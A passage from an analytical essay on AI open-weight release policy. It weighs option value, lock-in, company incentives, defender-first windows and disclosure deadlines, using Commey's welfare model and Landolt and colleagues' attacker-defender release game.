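Losing users to another supplier is less clearly irreversible. 华尔街见闻 reports that most American open-weight models above 100 billion parameters published in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, explains in GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that a company that publishes weights benefits from an ecosystem it didn't have to build alone. Tools, tutorials and staff experience accumulate around its models, and a late arrival has to persuade people to give those up.

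The evidence that this lasts is weak. Meta's Llama was once the obvious open model to build on, but @IT's *中国製AIが上位を占有、米国製AIに3倍差* (2026) reports that by March 2026 people had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 942 million times and Llama 476 million times. The share of OpenRouter's traffic that went to Chinese open models rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to over 45 per cent in April 2026. A market that can move so far in about 18 months can presumably move back. But OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, and UA.News cites an analysis by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in which American models still had 81 per cent of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026.

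The worked example shows how much lock-in it would take to change the decision. Suppose the delay permanently destroys a share s of the good outcome. If the tests are certain to be conclusive, waiting is worth 42(1 - s), which beats the 22 from publishing now as long as s is below 48 per cent. If the tests are conclusive only two times in three, waiting is worth 42(1 - s) - 10, and s has to be below 24 per cent.

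A supplier's loss isn't always society's loss. If users do equally well with Qwen, the developer has lost customers through the delay, and its country has perhaps lost some influence, but users have lost little. *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial in the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times, warns against relying on a single supplier, because one government could then switch off another country's AI overnight. That danger comes from hosted access, although a foreign government can also stop the next version of an open-weight model from reaching users abroad.

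Concentration of power is the most serious irreversible loss that withholding might cause. If only a few companies held the strongest models, they could use the profits, and the models themselves, to build the next generation, and might gain enough influence over governments to prevent anyone from weakening their control. A six-month delay by one developer adds very little to this danger, but years of withholding by every leading developer could add a great deal. Open weights don't remove the danger, because running them still takes expensive chips, and Nvidia, the main maker of those chips, has also acquired Hugging Face.

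Commey's model of release policies allows for losses of this kind. Hosted access can carry a one-time loss from a security breach at the provider, political capture or a failure that hits all users at once, but his baseline sets this loss to zero. He then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Hosted access was the best of his four policies in 25.8 per cent of combinations when the loss was in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 12.7 per cent when it was in the highest quarter. Raising the benefits of openness from the bottom quarter of their range to the top cut the share from 31.5 to 6.5 per cent. These shares depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities. Still, an analyst who assigns an irreversible loss to publication and none to withholding partly determines the result by assumption.

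### A developer that prefers to keep the option

The arithmetic so far assumes that a developer will publish a model that passes its tests. Let q be the chance that it does. Waiting for a perfect test is worth 42q to society and publishing now is worth 22, so waiting is better only if q is above 52 per cent. If the tests give an answer only two times in three, q has to be above 69 per cent. An outsider who thinks a company is more likely than not to keep a safe model closed should therefore give no weight to the company's appeal to option value, even if the tests are excellent.

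Companies have good reasons to keep q low. According to Mozilla's July summary of its report, open models handle roughly a third of AI use but earn 4 per cent of the revenue. If both figures describe the same market, which is uncertain, a unit of use brings in about a twelfth as much when the model is open. A company that publishes its best model also lets other firms sell access to it. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2, which it wasn't selling, but not GPT-3, which it was. This fits these incentives, but two decisions by one company are thin evidence.

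Signing the July letter didn't change those incentives. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) points out that Google and OpenAI signed although they depend on the same closed business model as Anthropic, the only frontier lab that declined. The letter asks the government not to restrict open weights but doesn't commit any signatory to publish its own weights.

Other companies have private reasons to publish too soon. Meta can undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business, as Hindustan Times notes, and Nvidia sells more chips when many small firms run models. Commey describes a private lab as maximising its profit minus a share of the harm it causes. In the worked example, waiting avoids an expected loss of 30. A company that bears a tenth of the harm counts this loss as 3, so it will publish at once if releasing six months earlier is worth more than 3 to it, even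 though society would gain 20 by waiting.

The two distortions can lead both kinds of company to make the wrong decision about the same model. A chipmaker might publish it before anyone has tested it, and a company that sells hosted access might keep it closed after it has passed every test. Each could honestly say that it had weighed the risks and benefits, even though it had left out those that fall on other people.

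Substitutes limit the public's loss when a closed company is reluctant to publish its model weights. If another developer publishes a comparable model four months after the tests come out well, the public loses four months of benefit rather than 60. The loss becomes large if the companies that now publish their strongest models start to earn most of their money from hosted access, because every developer that could publish would then have the same reason not to.

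## Policies between immediate release and permanent withholding

A developer can choose a policy between publishing everything immediately and keeping everything private. It can offer hosted access first, or a *defender-first window*, in which selected defenders get the model before its weights become public. It can also set a later publication date, or publish a smaller or filtered version and withhold the full one. Each policy postpones a different part of the irreversible step.

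| Policy | What the developer can't take back | What it can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access first | Answers already given, including any that rivals used for distillation | Whether to publish the weights, and who may use the model |
| Defender-first window on its own servers | What the defenders have learned | The same |
| Defender-first window with copies of the weights | The defenders' copies | Whether the public gets the weights, unless a defender leaks them |
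| Fixed delay | Nothing until the date arrives | Very little, if it treats the date as a promise |
| Smaller or filtered version | The abilities of that version | Whether to publish the rest |

### Using the option a part at a time

In the worked example, waiting for a perfect test was worth 42. Suppose the developer also publishes a smaller version today. The smaller version brings a share g of the benefit that users would otherwise forgo during the six months, and does a share h of the damage if the model turns out to be dangerous. Publishing it adds 10g and subtracts 0.3 × 100h, or 30h, so it is worthwhile if g is more than three times h. A version with half the benefit and a tenth of the damage raises the value of waiting from 42 to 44. A version with half of each lowers it to 32.

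OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 followed this pattern. Filtering the training data can make h small without reducing g much, though people can restore some of what the filter removed. Making the model smaller is cruder, because more people may be able to run a weaker model. A fraudster might do more damage with a modest model on his own laptop than with a stronger one that needs a data centre. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish between a model being available and people having the hardware and skill to use it. The smaller version of gpt-oss runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have, and the larger one needs a single chip with 80 gigabytes.

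Hosted access postpones publication and still gives users some of the benefit. If they get 7 of the 10 units they would otherwise forgo, waiting is worth 49. However, hosting also helps rivals who distil the answers. With a perfect test, each increase of 0.1 in r, the chance that someone publishes a substitute before the developer decides, lowers the value of waiting by 3. Hosting is therefore worthwhile unless it raises r by more than about 0.23. It also has to last long enough for the developer to learn from use. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 eleven days after it opened hosted access, which left little time for that.

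In a defender-first window, the risk of a leak depends on whether defenders receive copies of the weights. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview on its own servers when it gave selected organisations early access. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, report that Mozilla used this access to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release, about ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. If a developer instead sends the weights to 50 organisations, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking them in any month, the chance that the weights are still private after four months is 0.99 to the power of 200, or 13 per cent. If the monthly chance is 0.1 per cent, the figure is 82 per cent.

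A fixed delay, such as Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3, postpones the full release but gives up most of the right to cancel it. A developer can keep that right by attaching a condition to the date. American labs want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that labs accepting this protection publish capable open-weight versions on a predictable schedule, once the models have passed independent risk evaluations. Özcan and colleagues also want evidence of safety to determine how open a model is, but they put more weight on the evidence than on a timetable.

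The timetable would help with companies that would rather keep a safe model closed. If a company has promised weights by June, customers will notice a missed deadline and ask what the evaluators found. Without a date, the evaluation can go on indefinitely. The condition is harder to get right. The Manhattan Institute wants released models to outperform Chinese open models, be safe to publish, and not threaten the labs' intellectual property, but it concedes that the range of such models may be narrow. A model that outperforms every public one also adds to what criminals can do, so evaluators could not approve it on the grounds that an equally capable model was already available.

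### Commey's model of four policies

Commey compares several of these policies in one model. His paper is a single-author preprint, and he chose its inputs to illustrate the argument rather than estimating them from data. The results show how the considerations interact, but they are not forecasts.

In the model, a laboratory has finished an AI system that can help both attackers and defenders. It chooses among four policies:

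- controlled access, which means hosted or otherwise restricted use
- a defender-first window of length τ, followed by publication with safeguards
- immediate publication with safeguards
- immediate publication with minimal restrictions

As before, sophisticated adversaries find substitutes at a yearly rate of λ_S and defenders at λ_D. The number of opportunistic misusers grows as the model becomes easier to obtain.

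Harm from the sophisticated adversaries depends on how far they are ahead of the defenders:

gap = Δ₀ + q_S X_S - (q_D + ηn) X_D

Δ₀ is the gap before anyone has the model. X_S is 0 until the adversaries have the model or a substitute and 1 afterwards, and X_D is defined the same way for defenders. The model adds q_S to the adversaries' capability and q_D to the defenders'. The last term, ηn, is the extra protection from having many independent defenders, where n is the policy's reach and η measures how productive wide participation is.

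Commey turns the gap into harm with a curve that gets steeper as the adversaries pull ahead. With his baseline inputs and controlled access, harm runs at 0.46 a year when neither side has the capability, 0.12 when only defenders have it, 0.49 when both do, and 1.24 when only adversaries do. The welfare of a policy is then

W = ∫ e^(-ρt) [b(t) - H(t)] dt - I, for t from 0 to infinity

where b(t) is the yearly benefit to users, H(t) is the expected yearly harm, including opportunistic misuse, and ρ is the discount rate. The last term, I, is a one-time irreversibility cost. It stands for expected losses that arise because nobody can recall the weights, and it leaves out ordinary misuse, which H(t) already counts. In the baseline, I is 0 for controlled access, 0.38 for safeguarded weights and 0.52 for minimally restricted ones.

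Commey assumes that sophisticated users strip out the safeguards on published weights, so the safeguards affect only other users. They deter 62 per cent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the capability defenders gain from the model by 13 per cent.

### How fast adversaries have to be

Commey proves that, as adversaries get faster at finding substitutes, release can overtake controlled access, and that it does so at most once. He uses a simpler version of the model in which harm rises in a straight line with the gap. Let M be the discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the first day. Let N be the net value of everything else that release changes, which is the extra benefit and defensive work minus the extra opportunistic misuse and the irreversibility cost. Controlled access prevents a share ρ/(λ_S + ρ) of M, because adversaries have to wait for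 a substitute. Release is therefore better when

N > M × ρ/(λ_S + ρ)

which is the same as λ_S > ρ(M/N - 1). Commey writes the threshold in other symbols, but it is the same number.

With his discount rate of 0.35 and M at 4, an N of 2 puts the threshold at 0.35 a year, so release is better if adversaries would find a substitute in less than 34 months on average. That limit falls to about 11 months if N is 1 and about four months if N is 0.4. Stronger returns to wide participation in defence raise N and so lower the threshold, as long as publication reaches more defenders than controlled access does. There is no threshold if N is negative, because controlled access is then better however fast the adversaries are, or if N is greater than M, because release is then better even if they would never find a substitute.

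With AISI's lag of four to seven months for hacking, this formula implies that controlled access prevents only 10 to 17 per cent of M. This makes a weaker case for release than it seems to, because the formula assumes that N keeps accumulating for as long as the developer withholds the weights. When the substitute is a rival's public model, honest users and opportunists get it on the same day as the adversaries. N then stops accumulating too, and the lag cancels out as it did in T(H - B). The threshold is useful when adversaries have private routes, such as theft or secret development, and can have the capability for years while everyone else goes without.

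### The baseline scores

At baseline, the best policy is a defender-first window of 1.72 years, with a score of -1.067. Safeguarded open weights score -1.112, controlled access -1.459 and minimally restricted weights -1.955. The negative scores mean only that the harms Commey counts exceed the benefits. His equations do reproduce all four scores from the inputs he lists, and they also show what each score consists of:

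| Policy | Benefit | Harm from the gap | Opportunistic misuse | Irreversibility cost | Cost of delay | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 1.72 years | 0.752 | 1.038 | 0.401 | 0.208 | 0.172 | -1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.971 | 1.030 | 0.673 | 0.380 | 0 | -1.112 |
| Controlled access | 0.229 | 1.617 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 | -1.459 |
| Minimally restricted weights | 1.143 | 0.807 | 1.771 | 0.520 | 0 | -1.955 |

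The window comes out ahead of immediate safeguarded release because it postpones opportunistic misuse and the loss from irreversibility. At a discount rate of 0.35, a loss postponed by 1.72 years counts for only 55 per cent as much, which raises the window's score by 0.172, almost four times its lead over safeguarded release. If the loss counted in full whenever it happened, the window would score -1.239 and come second. The harm from the gap is almost the same under both policies. The defenders' head start helps at first, but for the 1.72 years of the window the model also reaches fewer than half as many defenders as publication would.

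Discounting that loss makes sense if ρ stands for how quickly models go out of date, since a model published after two years may be less dangerous relative to what else is available by then. It makes less sense if the loss is people's lives, because a death in 2028 is as bad as one in 2026.

Controlled access scores badly partly because Commey's model treats the developer's own service as no use to defenders, who must wait for a substitute. That wait averages 1.43 years in the baseline, while the defenders selected for a window need about five months to put the model to use. If hosted customers were as quick, controlled access would score -1.102, slightly better than safeguarded weights. If the service also reached as many defenders as the window does, controlled access would score -0.922, the best of any policy. A provider that supported hospitals and software maintainers well, and whose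 filters didn't hinder them, might therefore have less reason to publish its weights than Commey's ranking suggests.

The laboratory in the model also commits to the length of the window at the start and learns nothing during it. The window's score therefore includes no quasi-option value. A developer that could cancel publication after a bad test result would do at least as well as this laboratory.

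### What happens when the inputs change

Safeguarded open weights scored highest in 43.6 per cent of Commey's 2,048 combinations of inputs, the defender-first window in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimally restricted weights in 6.8 per cent.

When he narrowed the input ranges, controlled access won only 7.7 per cent of the combinations, and when he widened them it won 32.3 per cent, almost level with safeguarded weights at 33.4. The level of opportunistic misuse mattered more than the adversaries' speed, which gets most of the attention in arguments about withholding. Controlled access won 2.5 per cent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2 per cent in the highest, compared with 25.3 per cent where adversaries were slowest and 12.9 per cent where they were fastest.

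The best length for a window is even less certain. Commey capped windows at two years, and the baseline result of 1.72 years is close enough to the cap that he warns against treating it as a recommendation. The window won in 642 cases, but in 118 of them it won by less than 0.01. In some of the near ties he examined, the best window lasted either a few days or nearly two years.

### Whether defenders finish in time

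A head start protects people only if defenders finish using it before the adversaries have an equivalent model and before the weights become public. Suppose selected defenders finish at a constant rate of μ per year. The chance that they finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(-μt)dt, and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute is e^(-λ_S t). Multiplying the two and adding up over the window gives

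∫ μe^(-μt) e^(-λ_S t) dt from 0 to τ = μ/(μ + λ_S) × (1 - e^(-(μ + λ_S)τ))

The first factor is the chance that defenders would win a race with no time limit. The second accounts for the window ending.

In one of Commey's examples, μ is 0.5 and λ_S is 4, so defenders need two years on average and adversaries need three months. A one-year window then succeeds with probability 0.111 × 0.989, or about 11 per cent. Extending the window indefinitely would add a tenth of a percentage point.

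Estimates for hacking are less discouraging if defenders are quick. AISI's lag of four to seven months gives a λ_S of 3 or 1.7 a year. Landolt and colleagues use the security company Edgescan's finding that software firms take about 63 days on average to fix a flaw, which gives a μ of 5.8 a year. The table compares these firms with defenders that take a year, such as understaffed hospitals.

| Length of window | 63 days to fix, 4 months to a substitute | 63 days, 7 months | 1 year, 4 months | 1 year, 7 months |
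|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 19% | 19% | 4% | 4% |
| 3 months | 59% | 65% | 16% | 18% |
| 6 months | 65% | 75% | 22% | 27% |
| No limit | 66% | 77% | 25% | 37% |

When defenders are quick, almost all the protection comes in the first six months. Doubling a three-month window adds 6 to 10 percentage points of protection, while cutting the time defenders take from a year to 63 days adds more than 40. Money spent on helping hospitals install patches would probably improve safety more than a longer window would.

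The figures for quick defenders are probably too high, because 63 days covers repairing known flaws but not finding new ones. Adversaries could also use theft or distillation instead of waiting for a rival's public release. If that would take them a year on average, λ_S rises from 3 to 4 and the chance for a three-month window falls from 59 to 54 per cent. On the other hand, a constant rate allows a substitute to appear in the first week, which is unlikely unless a rival is already close. If the substitute took exactly four months, the chance would be 77 per cent.

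Defenders may also slow down as the models improve. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in October that people called "Black October", and cites a Wall Street Journal report that the people who respond to cyberattacks were strained. Lambert, who writes a newsletter about open models, thinks this looks like the system working, because more people have joined the effort to patch the internet. But a longer queue of repairs means a lower μ. If the average repair took 126 days instead of 63, the chance of success in a three-month window would fall from 59 to 38 per cent. A strong model that finds thousands of new flaws during the window could also lengthen the queue.

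### Deadlines for disclosing software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's software face a choice similar to that of a developer deciding whether to release model weights. They can tell the public at once, which warns users but also helps attackers, or tell only the company and give it time to write a patch. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled a planner who sets how long the flaw is kept secret and a vendor who decides when to release a patch. According to Landolt and colleagues' summary, the best deadline is long enough for the vendor to finish the patch but short enough to make it hurry.

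In a simplified example, suppose a secret flaw does users 1 unit of harm a week, because a few attackers find it independently, and a public flaw without a patch does 20 units a week. The vendor can write a patch in eight weeks but would take 30 without a deadline, which would do 30 units of harm. An eight-week deadline reduces the harm to 8 units. A four-week deadline raises it to 84, because the flaw is public for four weeks before the patch is ready.

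Landolt and colleagues explain that the usual 90-day deadline for disclosing a software flaw, sometimes extended by 30 days, works only while attackers don't already know the flaw, vendors patch it before attackers rediscover it, and attackers need a long time to turn a patch into an attack. They argue that AI is weakening all three conditions, and that the time from patch to attack has fallen from days or weeks to hours.

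The same incentive applies to model weights. A hospital with early access has more reason to finish its repairs if it knows that everyone will have the model in June. If a developer keeps extending the window until all defenders are ready, they may never be ready. But a developer that is still learning about the model needs to be able to move the date. A 90-day window with a limited extension is a compromise, if the developer says in advance what would justify the extension.

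The comparison breaks down once the deadline passes. A vendor has little to fear from the publication of a flaw once it has patched the flaw and its users have installed the patch. But a model can keep finding flaws in software that nobody checked during the window or that programmers wrote afterwards. No patch makes the weights safe to publish, so defenders need a way to keep up after the window closes.

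### Landolt and colleagues' release game

Landolt and colleagues apply the reasoning about deadlines to the release of AI models. In their game, a lab commits to a window during which defenders have the new model and attackers have only the previous one. The two sides compete over a few software flaws for 48 weekly rounds. An attacker has to find a flaw and build an attack, while a defender has to find the flaw and write, test and ship a patch, which users take another nine weeks to install. Attackers can also study the shipped patch to learn how to attack systems that haven't installed it.

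Nobody has measured how likely a model is to complete each step of an attack or a patch in a week, so Landolt and colleagues gave benchmark results to GPT-5.1 and had it estimate the rates while playing five different security experts. For Mythos Preview, the average estimates were 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an attack, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. The average time for a step is one divided by its rate, so an attacker with Mythos needs about 7 weeks and a defender with Mythos needs about 10, including a week to ship the patch. An attacker who still has Claude Opus 4.6 needs about 12. Releasing Mythos to both sides at once therefore lets the attacker finish about three weeks before the defender, while a window in which only defenders have it lets them ship the patch first.

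The attackers' lead, which Landolt and colleagues attribute to the defenders' longer list of steps, may be recent. At the rates they give for GPT-4o, the attacker takes 39 weeks and the defender 35. The attacker becomes faster only with Claude Opus 4.5. If the estimates are roughly right, attackers went ahead because models improved faster at attacking than at patching, and a model unusually good at patching could put defenders ahead again.

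Landolt and colleagues find that for the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, the lab's best policy is a window of 24 weeks before public release, which reduces the frequency of attacks from 0.34 under immediate release to 0.27. When they varied the estimated rates at random, some window was the best policy in 80 to 95 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Its length is much less certain. The best window is 24 weeks when attackers and defenders compete over two flaws, but 12 weeks when they compete over one. It also depends on the cost of delay, which the researchers could not measure. They set this cost at a twentieth of the damage from a week of attacks on unpatched systems, a value they chose from the range in which a window of limited length is best.

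In this game, no rival publishes anything, so attackers have only the old model until the lab releases the new one. At the lags AISI measured for hacking, someone else would probably have published a substitute before the 168 days were up. Commey's formula includes this risk, which is why it gives such small gains for windows longer than six months.

Landolt and colleagues also don't distinguish between hosted access and published weights. In their game, release means that attackers get the new capability, whether through an account or a download. Their result supports giving defenders the first turn with any model, but it doesn't settle whether the weights should be published afterward.

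### What a developer would have to measure

Commey lists six quantities that his model needs and nobody has measured. Some would be much harder to measure than others.

The easiest thing to measure is how long defenders take to turn access into protection. A developer running an early-access window can record when each organisation gets the model, when it has a tested patch, and how many machines have installed the patch. It could publish this information without revealing any flaws. Commey suggests tying a window to such milestones, because elapsed time alone doesn't show whether anyone is safer.

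A developer with a hosted service can also measure how often its safeguards refuse legitimate security work, how long defenders wait for an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive data on their own machines. Those figures would have been useful to Hugging Face in July.

How long defenders would need to find a substitute is harder to estimate, because it requires asking people outside the programme, such as hospitals and volunteer maintainers, what they could use instead and what it would cost them. Comparing the selected defenders with outsiders who use an older open-weight model could show the value of wider participation. If the outsiders report many valid flaws that the selected defenders missed, a window restricted to those defenders leaves a lot unprotected.

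It is even harder to estimate how many opportunists a convenient public model would enable. Blocked accounts on a hosted service give some idea of how many people try to misuse it, but not of how many would succeed without the filters. Police and banks might learn more by investigating how criminals have used models that are already public, though evidence from the offenders' own computers will always be incomplete.

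The time that sophisticated adversaries need to find a substitute is the hardest quantity to measure. The lag before an equivalent model is publicly released sets an upper limit, since anyone can use that model. Intelligence agencies may know how much sooner adversaries could get one by private routes such as theft or distillation. Companies can detect some attempts at distillation, but a competent thief would leave the developer unaware that anyone else had its model.

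A developer also needs to estimate how much users lose from each month of delay. Commey had to assume a figure, as did Landolt and colleagues, in whose game a higher loss shortens the best window. Commey recommends that a release decision specify the period it covers, the groups it affects and the events that would reopen it, such as new foreign weights, a sharp fall in running costs, or defenders' failure to deploy the fixes they had promised. Slow repairs could be a reason to extend the window or a sign that extending it would achieve nothing, and a developer could tell which only from records of who patched what, and when.
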